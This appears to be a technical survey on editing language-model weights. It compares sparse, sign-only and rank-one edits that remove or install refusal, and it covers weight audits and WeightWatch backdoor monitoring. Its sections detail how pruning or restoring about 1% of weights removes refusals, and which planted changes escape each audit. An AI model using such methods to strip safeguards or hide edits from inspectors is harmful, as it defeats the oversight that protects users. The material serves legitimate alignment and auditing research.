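Scaling down the whole update raised pass@1 by 3.4 points (95% interval 2.4 to 4.5), while none of the tail edits had a clear effect. On this test, the improvement came from making the update smaller, and shrinking only the tail improved pass@1 less. A smaller update may also explain the earlier results from truncated AuditBench adapters and filtered safety updates.

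Scaling did not improve accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, although the interval for the change (−7.1 to +0.9 points) includes zero. The scaling factor was also smaller in this test, at about two-thirds, judging by the energy shares.

The GPQA-Diamond result is weak evidence that scaling damages knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the unedited model barely beat that. The share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 3.5% to 8.7%, and accuracy among completed answers fell only from about 26.8% to 25.1%. The chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 46.6% to 54.0%. Four independent guesses would succeed 68% of the time, so this increase may only mean that the answers became more varied.

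### One sign for each weight

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reduces an update to one sign per weight and one scale per matrix, and shows how much can survive without the sizes of the individual changes. It starts each scale at the average absolute change, then adjusts it with a short round of training to match the fine-tuned model's outputs on generic text.

The table shows results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K, and MT-Bench (conversations scored out of 10). The rank-128 version takes as much memory as the signs.

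| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Full chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs with the average scale | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Signs with a tuned scale | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Strongest 128 directions | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |

An update with the right signs can fail because its scale is wrong. An update reduced to its signs and an untuned scale kept 34% of the TruthfulQA improvement. Tuning the scale, which is one number per matrix, raised this to 94% without changing any signs. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score was 41.6 before tuning, worse than the base model's 44.8, and 51.4 after tuning, close to the full chat model's 52.8.

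A BitDelta update is not sparse, since it changes every weight in a matrix by the same amount, up or down. It also generally has high rank, unless the signs follow a simple pattern. If the entries of the full update are roughly Gaussian, the BitDelta version has a cosine similarity to it of √(2/π), or about 0.80. With the scale set to the average magnitude of those entries, the BitDelta version would produce about 64% of the full update's effect, to first order, when the gradient is proportional to the full update. Restoring the full effect would require a scale about 1.6 times as large, which may help to explain why tuning the scale matters.

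Keeping the signs of individual weights can still lose a direction. BitDelta would turn both A and B into a matrix of four 2s, which gives the same output as they do for the input (1, 1) but gives zero for (1, −1). Using a separate scale for each row or column can recover some such differences, but not this one, because every row and column of A and B has the same average. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) tested such scales and reports average scores of 70.23, 71.71 and 71.00, compared with 69.95, 71.05 and 71.06 for a single scale. The uncompressed models scored 69.26, 71.34 and 70.74, so these benchmarks may be too insensitive to show what either method loses.

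An update can keep its effect even if some of its signs are wrong. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* describes an experiment that reversed a random subset of the weight changes in Llama 3 8B and enlarged the others to compensate. For example, if a tenth of the changes are reversed at full size, the rest must grow by 22%. Performance stayed close to the original fine-tuned model's when the reversed share and the size of the reversed changes were small. Like random dropping, this edit preserves the update's average effect but adds noise.

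The signs have received most attention from people who merge several fine-tuned models. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method that removes small changes and then resolves cases where two models move the same weight in opposite directions. But agreement between signs can be a side effect of overall similarity. If two updates have Gaussian entries and cosine similarity c, the expected share of matching signs is

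1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found that pairs of fine-tuned models agreed on 66.5% of signs, while this formula predicted 65.0%, so the formula accounts for most of the agreement. Agreement rose to 88.4% among the weights whose changes were in the largest fifth in both models.

A one-bit update can preserve general skills better than it preserves a loss of refusal. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on small sets of harmful examples and compressed the updates with BitDelta. The compressed Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on trivia questions but were much less harmful than the uncompressed ones. The effect was much weaker for Mistral. Compression may weaken the harmful behaviour because the scale is tuned on ordinary text, which that behaviour rarely affects. Testing several fixed scales would show whether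 the harmful change was missing from the signs or only too weak.

### Where scaling stops being linear

Sign reversal and scaling work predictably only while the first-order approximation holds. If S is the behaviour we measure, a better approximation adds a second term:

S(λ) ≈ S(0) + aλ + bλ²

Here a is ⟨G, Δ⟩, the first-order effect from the earlier section, and b measures how the gradient changes along the update. Reversing the sign of λ reverses only the first term. Pretraining has brought a model close to its best performance on general text, so for general ability a should be small and b should be negative. Adding and subtracting an update would then damage general ability by similar amounts, and doubling λ would roughly quadruple that damage while only doubling the intended effect.

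The second term can also make the best size less than 1. For example, if an update changed a score by 6λ − 4λ², the gain would be 2 points at λ = 1 but 2.25 points at λ = 0.75. These numbers are made up, but Altaf found this pattern on GSM8K.

Other experiments have found similar limits. *Look the Other Way* (2025) used task arithmetic to steer a molecule-design model away from unwanted properties. As λ rose from 0.05 to 1, the share of outputs that were valid molecules fell, while the share that met the design goals first rose and then fell. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that subtracting a toxic update more strongly also reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks. Removing the parts that the toxic update shared with other updates slowed this decline, which suggests that some of the damage comes from reversing useful changes.

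An experiment in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* shows how abruptly the first-order approximation can fail. It multiplied each weight change by the corresponding entry of the gradient of the model's error, then rescaled the change according to the sign of the product. Shrinking the changes with negative products by 10% and enlarging the others cut GSM8K accuracy from about 76% to 27%. Enlarging those with negative products by 10% and shrinking the others cut it to 0.15%. Under the approximation, one edit should have increased the error and the other reduced it, but both badly damaged the model. The same kind of rescaling did almost no harm when it depended only on the sign of the weight change.

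Very small edits can also fail because storing the model in bf16 erases much of the change. When Altaf scaled the whole Qwen3-0.6B update down by roughly half a percent, to match the size of an edit to its tail, bf16 storage erased 88% of the change.

Rank and subspace overlap are the same for an update and its reverse, and they do not measure how much the weights changed. The norm of the update measures its size. In the published pairs that Altaf measured, this norm ranged from 0.3% to 156% of the norm of the original weights. Cosine similarity to an update with a known effect indicates the sign. In the work that introduced contrastive weight steering, the cosine between a fine-tuning update and an "evil" direction usually identified models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment.

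Knowing the sign and size of an update isn't enough to determine how behaviour changes between the original model and the fully updated one. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), a study of robot control, multiplies each adapter's update by a factor α between 0 and 1 and compares adapters at the same distance from the original weights, α‖ΔW‖. Plotting refusal and general ability against this distance would show whether a rank-one or sparse edit fails because its direction is wrong or because it is too small or too large.

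## When edits to a few weights do change safety behaviour

A sparse edit can keep only the largest entries of an existing update, or it can change weights chosen for their effect on safety behaviour. Karamat and Chamon tried both on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, and got very different results.

Their low-rank intervention removes the part of each weight matrix's output that lies along directions typical of refusals but not of ordinary replies. They kept only the largest entries of this change and tested the model on 100 harmful requests, with and without adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to make a model comply. The last column gives accuracy on a small set of general benchmarks, where the unmodified model scores 52.2%.

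| Entries kept | ASR | ASR with suffix | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 98% | 49.3% |
| Largest 10% | 71% | 85% | 50.1% |
| Largest 1% | 36% | 25% | 50.7% |
| Largest 0.1% | 20% | 18% | 51.8% |

Using only the largest 1% of entries, about 65 million weights, gives an attack success rate less than half that of the full intervention. Karamat and Chamon's other method, which zeroes the weights that matter mainly for refusals, did much better, so the first result doesn't show that sparse edits fail in general.

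| Where the chosen weights are | Share of the model | ASR | ASR with suffix | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matrices | 2.95% | 91% | 97% | 47.1% |
| MLP matrices | 1.87% | 86% | 94% | 49.7% |
| MLP and attention output matrices | 0.23% | 58% | 60% | 51.3% |
| MLP output matrices | 0.19% | 53% | 56% | 51.6% |
| Attention output matrices | 0.04% | 20% | 14% | 52.0% |

The comparison is clearest in the MLP output matrices, which hold about 1.4 billion weights. Applying the full low-rank intervention there changed nearly all of those weights and gave an attack success rate of 51%. Setting fewer than 1% of them to zero gave 53%, with almost the same general ability. Keeping only the largest 10% of the low-rank changes in the same matrices gave 32%, although it changed about eleven times as many weights as the zeroing edit.

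An entry of the low-rank intervention can evidently be large without mattering much for refusal. To first order, keeping an update's largest entries is the best choice only if the update is proportional to the gradient of the behaviour. Karamat and Chamon built their intervention from the model's outputs during refusals, so it isn't necessarily close to that gradient.

These results have several weaknesses. Karamat and Chamon relied on keyword matching and don't report the unmodified model's ASR, so some of the 20% ASR from the weakest edit in each table may have nothing to do with the edit. For the weaker edits, the suffixes lowered the ASR instead of raising it, perhaps because they no longer suited the edited model. Karamat and Chamon ran no control with randomly chosen weights. They also didn't enlarge the surviving entries, although in the earlier worked example the largest 1% had to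 grow 4.7 times to keep the full effect. The intervention projects out part of the existing weights, so it is not a fine-tuning update, and it isn't limited to one direction per matrix.

### Where the 3% figure comes from

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested two approaches, removing individual weights and removing directions from weight matrices, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. In the smaller model, removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%, both in normal use and under two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions from each matrix also greatly increased the ASR while preserving accuracy. Removing only six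 directions from each matrix raised the ASR in normal use to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

Wei and colleagues summarise these results as 3% of the parameters and 2.5% of the ranks. The first percentage counts individual weights and the second counts ranks, so they can't be used to compare the sizes of the two kinds of edit. For a square matrix of width 4,096, 3% of the entries is about 500,000 weights, while an update of rank 100, which is about 2.5% of the full rank, takes about 810,000 numbers to describe. An update of rank six takes about 49,000.

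Edits had to separate safety from ordinary ability to leave the model usable. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for safety, without sparing those that also mattered for ordinary replies, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing the strongest direction in each matrix's outputs during refusals reduced accuracy to 38%. Arditi and colleagues also removed a single direction, but they chose the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and their models remained usable. Most of what a matrix outputs during a refusal is probably needed for writing any text, so choosing directions or weights by strength alone will mostly damage the model's general ability to write.

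Wei and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the activity of a single attention head, a small unit within an attention layer. For more than half of the heads, the classifier was over 95% accurate. But removing the best-scoring heads gave a lower attack success rate than removing the chosen weights, at the same level of general ability. A component can therefore contain information about harm even if refusal hardly depends on it.

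### Noise on the chosen weights

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the loss of refusal depends on which weights are damaged. They added random noise to 1% of the weights in each of several models, choosing the weights with their own score, with four earlier scores, or at random. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, so broken text was less likely to count as a successful attack than with keyword matching. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

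| Model | No noise | Random weights | Best earlier score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |

Adding noise to random weights had almost no effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, adding it to only 0.1% of the weights, chosen with the new score, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 42.4%. Results also differed between the scores, so a sparse edit may fail only because the editor chose the weights badly.

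The new score takes the gradient of a judge model's safety rating with respect to each weight and multiplies it by a measure of how much the weights vary. Selecting weights by this score is close to choosing the largest entries of the gradient G, which is the best choice to first order. However, the noise is as likely to push a weight in the safe direction as in the unsafe one, so to first order its average effect on safety is zero. The consistent rise in ASR must come from higher-order effects, or from refusal being easier to break than to strengthen. The experiment identifies weights that refusal is sensitive to, but it doesn't test a sparse edit with chosen signs. The main results also don't show how much the noise reduced general ability.

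The sensitive weights are in different places in different models, so an inspector can't rely on a fixed list of places to look. In Llama 3 and similar models, many were in the middle layers, in the attention matrices that determine what information passes between tokens. In Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, they were mainly in the late MLP layers. Karamat and Chamon found the strongest effects in the MLP output matrices of Llama 2.

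### Installing refusal by removing rows

Removing weights can also make a model refuse more, if those weights help it comply. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) sets whole rows of weight matrices to zero. Each row contains the weights that produce one output number. Zeroing a row, like changing a column, is a rank-one change, so an edit to 50 rows has rank at most 50.

One study tested whether seven methods for scoring rows of weights identify the ones that matter for ordinary text, by removing the rows that each method ranked as least important from five base models. A consistent ranking could still be wrong. Ranking rows by their average activity gave almost the same order from eight text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.99, but removing the lowest-ranked 30% from Llama 3.1 8B raised its perplexity to about 140,000. Removing the same share using the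 best method, which was less consistent, gave a perplexity of 66.

To install refusal, Eswar and colleagues removed rows that pushed a model towards complying with harmful requests but not with matched harmless ones. They identified these rows using two attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to an output, and a combination of the two. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the rows raised refusal of requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. The original model had refused 49% of the hate requests. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. The reported figures are the best from up to 36 settings for each case, and neighbouring settings were often 10 to 20 percentage points lower.

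The strictest control removed the same number of rows from each layer but chose them at random. This separates the effect of which rows were removed from the effect of which layers they came from. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused.

| Subject of requests | Rows removed | Chosen rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
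| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

For the first three subjects, this is strong evidence that the individual rows matter. The medical and legal results are harder to interpret because removing 10% of the rows severely damaged the model. Even when the chosen rows were removed, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell to about zero. The models with random rows removed may have been too damaged to refuse anything, which would exaggerate the difference.

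The edits for hate and crime also had large side effects. Refusals of harmless requests written to look suspicious rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. The classifier that detected refusals was also sensitive to stock phrases, and the experimenters had chosen the rows by their effect on the opening words of such phrases. But the models still refused 76% to 98% of hate and crime requests from a separate test set, so they had probably learned more than a phrase tied to the original questions.

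The two attribution methods selected mostly different rows, yet both installed refusal. The shared rows made up 3% to 6% of all the rows that either method selected, or 6% to 11% of each method's rows if the two sets are the same size. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal. This is likely, but the shared rows might account for much of the effect. Removing only the rows unique to each method would test this.

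Sparse edits succeed more easily because many different sets of weights would work, and an editor needs to find only one. For the same reason, the weights changed in a successful edit aren't necessarily where the model's refusal is stored.

### Undoing part of a chat update

The experiments so far zeroed existing weights or added noise to them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examines a real fine-tuning update by comparing base and chat versions of the same Llama models. Its method learns to rank the rows of all the weight matrices by importance. The researchers used it to find the rows where the change from base to chat mattered most for refusal, then restored those rows to their base values and left the rest of the chat model unchanged.

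Restoring 1% of the weights was enough to remove nearly all refusals from Llama 3.1 8B, and 2% was enough for a one-billion-parameter model. The table gives results for the larger model on two tests of harmful behaviour, where higher scores mean more harmful replies, and two tests of ability.

| Version | Weights changed | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
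| Chat model | – | 2.6 | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| Learned choice of rows restored | 1.0% | 84.0 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 |
| Gradient-based choice of rows restored | 1.0% | 59.5 | 95.8 | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 27.6% | 68.6 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| Base model, prompted to act as an assistant | – | 52.7 | 86.2 | 4.0 | 27.5 |

Restoring certain rows can therefore undo much of the model's refusal training without undoing the training that made it useful. The choice of rows mainly changes the side effects. Both sets of restored rows removed nearly all refusals on SORRY-Bench, but the gradient-based set also lowered the model's instruction-following score by a third.

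Removing the update from the selected 1% of weights shows that the other 99%, with their chat values, are not enough to maintain refusal. It does not show whether adding only the changes to that 1% to the base model would create refusal.

The table also compares a sparse edit with a rank-one edit of the same model, which is rare. The rank-one edit, which removes the refusal direction, was slightly less effective than restoring the learned choice of rows, but preserved the ability scores slightly better. However, Arora and colleagues trained their method on different requests but with the same scorer that produced the StrongREJECT results, whereas the refusal direction is simply a difference between averages. On SORRY-Bench, which they didn't use for training, the gap between the two edits was only about three points.

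The rank-one edit is also simpler than the 27.6% in the table makes it look. Given the original weights, all of its changes can be computed from one direction of 4,096 numbers, or about 66,000 bits at 16 bits each. The sparse edit restores about 20,000 of the model's 1.7 million rows, and recording which ones takes about 150,000 bits, even if the base weights are already available. The rank-one edit therefore takes fewer bits to describe, although it changes far more weights.

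### Sparse training compared with adapters

Sparse changes can also make models safer. Qi, Wu and colleagues trained three base models on examples of safe replies for 100 steps, adjusting only 1% of the weights. They compared this with low-rank adapters trained on the same examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench for one of their two training sets.

| Model | Before training | Random 1% | Adapter | Chosen 1% |
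|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 61.2% | 31.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.1% | 46.2% | 23.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 18.4% | 5.2% |

Editing the chosen weights worked better than the adapter on every model and with both training sets. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a safety change must be low-rank to work well. The exact figures are less certain, because another experiment with apparently the same settings gave 9.1% for Llama 3 and 10.1% for the larger Qwen model.

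The comparison also doesn't show that sparse updates are inherently better. One per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model is about 80 million weights, more than many adapters have, and Qi, Wu and colleagues don't say that they matched the number of trained weights. The best learning rate may also differ between adapters and individual weights, and training for 100 steps may favour whichever method learns faster. Plotting the attack success rate (ASR) against the size of each update would help separate these explanations.

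### Choosing weights by a signed contrast

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, used sparse edits to make models resist instructions to lie or to give sexist answers. These are narrower aims than refusing harmful requests in general. The method needs no training. For each input coordinate of a matrix, it measures how active the coordinate is when a prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour and when a matched prompt asks for the opposite. Each weight then receives the score

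sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| (v nⱼ⁻ − (1 − v) nⱼ⁺)

where nⱼ⁻ and nⱼ⁺ are the coordinate's activity in the unwanted and wanted cases, and v sets their relative weight. In the experiments on lying, the score was positive only if the coordinate was at least 2.7 times as active in the unwanted case. The edit multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by a common factor, which can shrink them, delete them or reverse their signs.

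An older method, similar to the one Wei and colleagues used, makes two lists of important weights and selects those that appear only on the list for unwanted behaviour. The table compares the methods' average results over five models.

| Method | Honest answers, LIARS' BENCH | Honest answers, AI Liar | Sexist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Prompt asking for honesty or fairness | 77.4% | 53.8% | 30.2% |
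| Activation steering | 78.7% | 74.8% | 50.9% |
| Sparse edit, separate lists | 76.6% | 72.3% | – |
| Sparse edit, signed contrast | 84.9% | 79.4% | 24.3% |

The signed contrast worked better than the two lists. The methods chose almost entirely different weights, so, as in the experiments with rows, more than one set of weights could change the behaviour. Some of the 4% of weights chosen for editing had little effect. Editing only the weights with positive scores gave 85.0% honest answers on the first benchmark, while editing only the near-zero ones that filled the rest of the quota gave 65.1%, close to the original rate.

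The size of the sparse edit's advantage depends on the baseline. For sexist answers, the edit was almost 27 points better than activation steering but only 6 points better than a prompt asking the model to be fair. Combining the edit with the prompt reduced the rate of sexist answers to 11.9%. For honesty, the edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically clear on only three of the five models.

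The edits also made four models 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as those in fiction. The models usually corrected the facts instead. In longer conversations, two of the four models tested were less honest with the edit than without it.

The edit may also have a fairly low rank. The bracketed part of the score depends only on the input coordinate, so weights with positive scores all lie in the columns for a limited set of coordinates, which limits the rank. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose the weights in a way that favours a low-rank edit, though they didn't set out to make one.

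### An edit that is sparse and low-rank by design

Models often refuse harmful requests in English but answer the same requests in other languages. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried to carry refusal over to those languages by changing only a selected set of MLP neurons, with a change of limited rank. They choose the change Δ to these neurons' weights that minimises

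‖XₕΔ − D‖² + γ‖XₛΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

Each row of Xₕ is the input to the neurons for a harmful request in a language other than English, and each row of Xₛ is the input for a harmless request. D is the difference between the neurons' target activations, taken from the English version of the request, and their current ones. The edit should move the activations for harmful requests towards the English pattern, leave those for harmless requests unchanged, and stay small. The constants γ and λ set the balance between these aims.

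Without a limit on rank, the solution is

Δ = (XₕᵀXₕ + γXₛᵀXₛ + λI)⁻¹XₕᵀD

As in the formula for factual edits, the inverse reduces the edit's effect on inputs that it should not affect. To limit the rank, Liang and colleagues rescale the inputs and then keep only the strongest singular directions. The rescaling makes a direction's strength reflect its effect on the whole objective, not just the size of the entries.

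The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests received an unsafe reply before and after the edit.

| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 61 → 27 | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 |
| Japanese | 149 → 81 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Bengali | 179 → 144 | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in most cases, but Bengali remained much less safe than English, and both Llama models became slightly worse in Hebrew. General knowledge and mathematics scores changed little in these models, but these tests don't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

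Increasing the rank made almost no difference. On the smallest Llama model, the edit lowered the average ASR from 28.3% to between 14.9% and 17.5% at every rank from 4 to 512, with no clear trend. A few directions were therefore enough, but Liang and colleagues didn't test rank one. Replacing their neurons with a set chosen by another method gave an ASR of 14.9%, so the exact choice of neurons may not matter much either, though a comparison with a random set is needed to tell whether it matters at all.

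An edit can be both sparse and low-rank, and this one is an example. It affects a small set of neurons along a few directions, so it should show up both in a list of changed neurons and in the singular values.

### Effects that do not add up

Methods that score weights one at a time assume that the effects of changing several weights roughly add up. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested much larger pieces of a model. In each of two pairs of models, it copied weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe version. The main tests used up to 30 harmful requests that the safer model refused and the less safe one answered.

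| Model pair and test | Attention weights copied | MLP weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 5 of 30 refused | 19 of 30 refused |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 5 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Copying only the safer model's MLP weights produced more refusals than copying only its attention weights in every case. The safer model refused all 30 requests, but the two partial copies together often accounted for far fewer. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, they accounted for at most four. The other 26 or more refusals needed both kinds of weights, or some of the few weights that belong to neither.

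Two weight changes can cause refusals together but not separately, even if the weights don't interact. Refusal is close to all-or-nothing, so each change could push a model halfway towards refusing, and the model would never refuse with only one change but always refuse with both. Someone who tests groups of weights one at a time could then wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In five of the six, adding more blocks eventually reduced refusals, and some selections of blocks did better than copying all the MLP weights. Zong and colleagues describe the effects as non-additive. A simpler explanation is that some blocks always reduce refusals, so the search adds them last. Measuring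 a block's effect with and without the others would show whether it depends on them.

Picking the best of several blocks on only 30 requests will favour some that did well by chance. Zong and colleagues report checking the patterns on larger sets of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each block is roughly a tenth of the model, so the experiment can't show how individual weights combine. It does show that a sparse edit's effect may differ greatly from the sum of its parts' separate effects, and a first-order score would not capture this difference.

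### Whether sparse edits fail

Sparse edits that changed between 0.2% and 4% of a model's weights have weakened refusal, strengthened it and reduced compliance with instructions to lie, in models from several families. The random controls in two of the studies make it unlikely that general damage to the model explains all of these effects.

Karamat and Chamon found that keeping only the largest entries of a low-rank change can lose much of its effect. Their evidence comes from one model and one scale, and they chose entries by size rather than by effect on refusal. Someone who selects weights for their effect on refusal doesn't have to reproduce the low-rank change at all.

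Rank-one and sparse edits can both remove refusal, but rank-one edits may do so with a smaller overall change to the weights. If a sparse edit sets 3% of a matrix's weights to zero, and those weights are of typical size, the norm of the change is √0.03, or about 17%, of the matrix's norm. Removing one typical output direction from a matrix with 4,096 outputs makes a change of only 1/64, or about 1.6%, of the matrix's norm, so the sparse edit is about eleven times as large.

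Restoring rows to their base values changes a model much less than setting weights to zero. If the restored 1% of rows had changed by a typical amount, the edit would have a tenth of the norm of the chat update. In the small Qwen model that Altaf measured, the chat update had 12.7% of the norm of the weights, so the edit would have about 1.3%, close to the figure for removing a direction. The two edits that Arora and colleagues compared may therefore have been similar in size. This is only an estimate, because the rows they chose may have changed more than average and the ratio for Llama may differ.

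None of these studies compares matched rank-one and sparse versions of the same safety update. A fair test would take one fine-tuning update that clearly changes refusal and compare its strongest direction in each matrix with sparse versions whose entries were chosen by size, by effect on refusal, or at random. It would test each version at several norms, with the same judge and the same checks for lost ability and refusal of harmless requests. If the rank-one version changed refusal at a norm where every sparse version did not, that would be good evidence for the strong claim about directions, at least for that update.

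## What weight audits can and cannot see

Rank-one and sparse edits can both change a model's refusal behaviour, so a weight audit has to look for both. A coordinate-level audit examines which individual weights or neurons changed and by how much, while a spectral audit examines the singular values and directions of the weight update.

The simplest coordinate-level check uses a file hash, a short string computed from every bit of a file. Changing a single bit almost certainly changes the hash, so a match with the publisher's hash confirms that the file is the original. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, because the hash changes whether someone fine-tunes the model, removes its refusals, or only converts it from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

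To audit a fine-tuned model, an inspector has to measure how its weights differ from the original model's. The inspector can count the changed weights, list the largest changes, or check a list of weights and neurons that earlier research linked to safety. The count depends heavily on rounding, and both lists depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream.

### How large a change has to be

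Suppose the update to a 4,096×4,096 matrix consists of one planted change plus independent Gaussian changes with standard deviation s, which stand in for ordinary fine-tuning.

In a matrix with 16.8 million random weight changes, the largest is usually about 5.4s, and only about 3% of such matrices contain a change above 6s. A single weight that moves by more than about 6s therefore stands out in a list of the largest changes. For a model with 250 matrices of this size, a safer cutoff is about 7s.

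The largest singular value of the random part is about 128s, but a planted direction can show up in the spectrum at half that size. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that adding a rank-one component to a large random matrix moves its largest singular value only if the component is above a certain threshold. For Gaussian changes in a matrix with m rows and n columns, the threshold is

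σ = (mn)^¼ × s

which is 64s here. Above it, the largest singular value of the whole update is σ + 4,096s²/σ. A component of 75s raises it from 128s to 129.6s, which is easy to see because random variation moves it by only about 0.2s. A component of 128s raises it to 160s.

Each audit misses changes that the other detects easily. A component at the threshold holds only 1/4,096 of the energy. If it is spread over the whole matrix, it typically changes each weight by 64s/4,096, or s/64, which is far too small to notice in a list of weight changes. If only one weight changes, σ is the size of that change, so the weight must move by 64s before the change shows in the spectrum.

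Some changes escape both. If every weight in one column moves by 0.5s, no single change stands out, and σ is only 32s. Adding up the energy in each row and column would reveal the change, because the column's total rises from about 4,096s² to 5,120s², and random variation in that total is only about 90s².

| Planted change | σ | Change per affected weight | List of largest changes | Singular values | Row and column totals |
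|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the matrix | 75s | 0.018s | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| One weight | 10s | 10s | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| One column | 32s | 0.5s | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The threshold depends on which of the edit's directions the inspector knows. If the inspector knows neither the read direction v nor the write direction u, σ must exceed 64s. An inspector who knows v can measure the length of ΔWv, and a component of about 21s is enough. If the inspector knows both, the random part of uᵀΔWv has a typical size of only s, so a component of a few s is enough. Listing the largest changes is a search of this last kind, with the coordinate axes as the known directions. It is very sensitive to edits along those axes but barely sensitive to others.

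### Why real fine-tuning is harder to screen

Real updates are not independent noise. In the instruction updates that Altaf measured in one small model, the strongest direction held about 4% of the energy. In a matrix of width 4,096, that share corresponds to a singular value about 820 times the typical change per weight. A planted component with a singular value 75 times the typical change would be above the threshold for random noise, but it could rank far below the update's strongest directions.

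The 6s cutoff is also unreliable if the changes vary more in size than Gaussian numbers do. For example, an update that consists of one spread-out direction has about 12,000 entries that are more than six times the typical size. These entries are normal for this kind of update, but an inspector using the cutoff would flag them all.

An inspector therefore needs to know how harmless fine-tuning changes the same model's weights. Even then, an unusually concentrated update is not necessarily suspicious, because the most concentrated updates in Altaf's experiments came from training on scrambled Wikipedia articles.

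### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses an update's strongest directions to monitor the model while it runs. It takes the 20 strongest write directions from each layer's attention output matrix and MLP output matrix. As the model processes ordinary text, the method records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any input that produces a value outside this range and widens the range to include that value.

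This design limits the number of false alarms. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets new extremes along several directions at once.

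Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. These models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The table shows how often WeightWatch had flagged the first exchange containing the trigger by the time the model finished replying.

| Training method | Triggered exchanges flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
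|---|---|---|
| Adapters, five types of trigger | 67% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types of trigger | 56% to 99% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned data | 99.8% | 0.7% |

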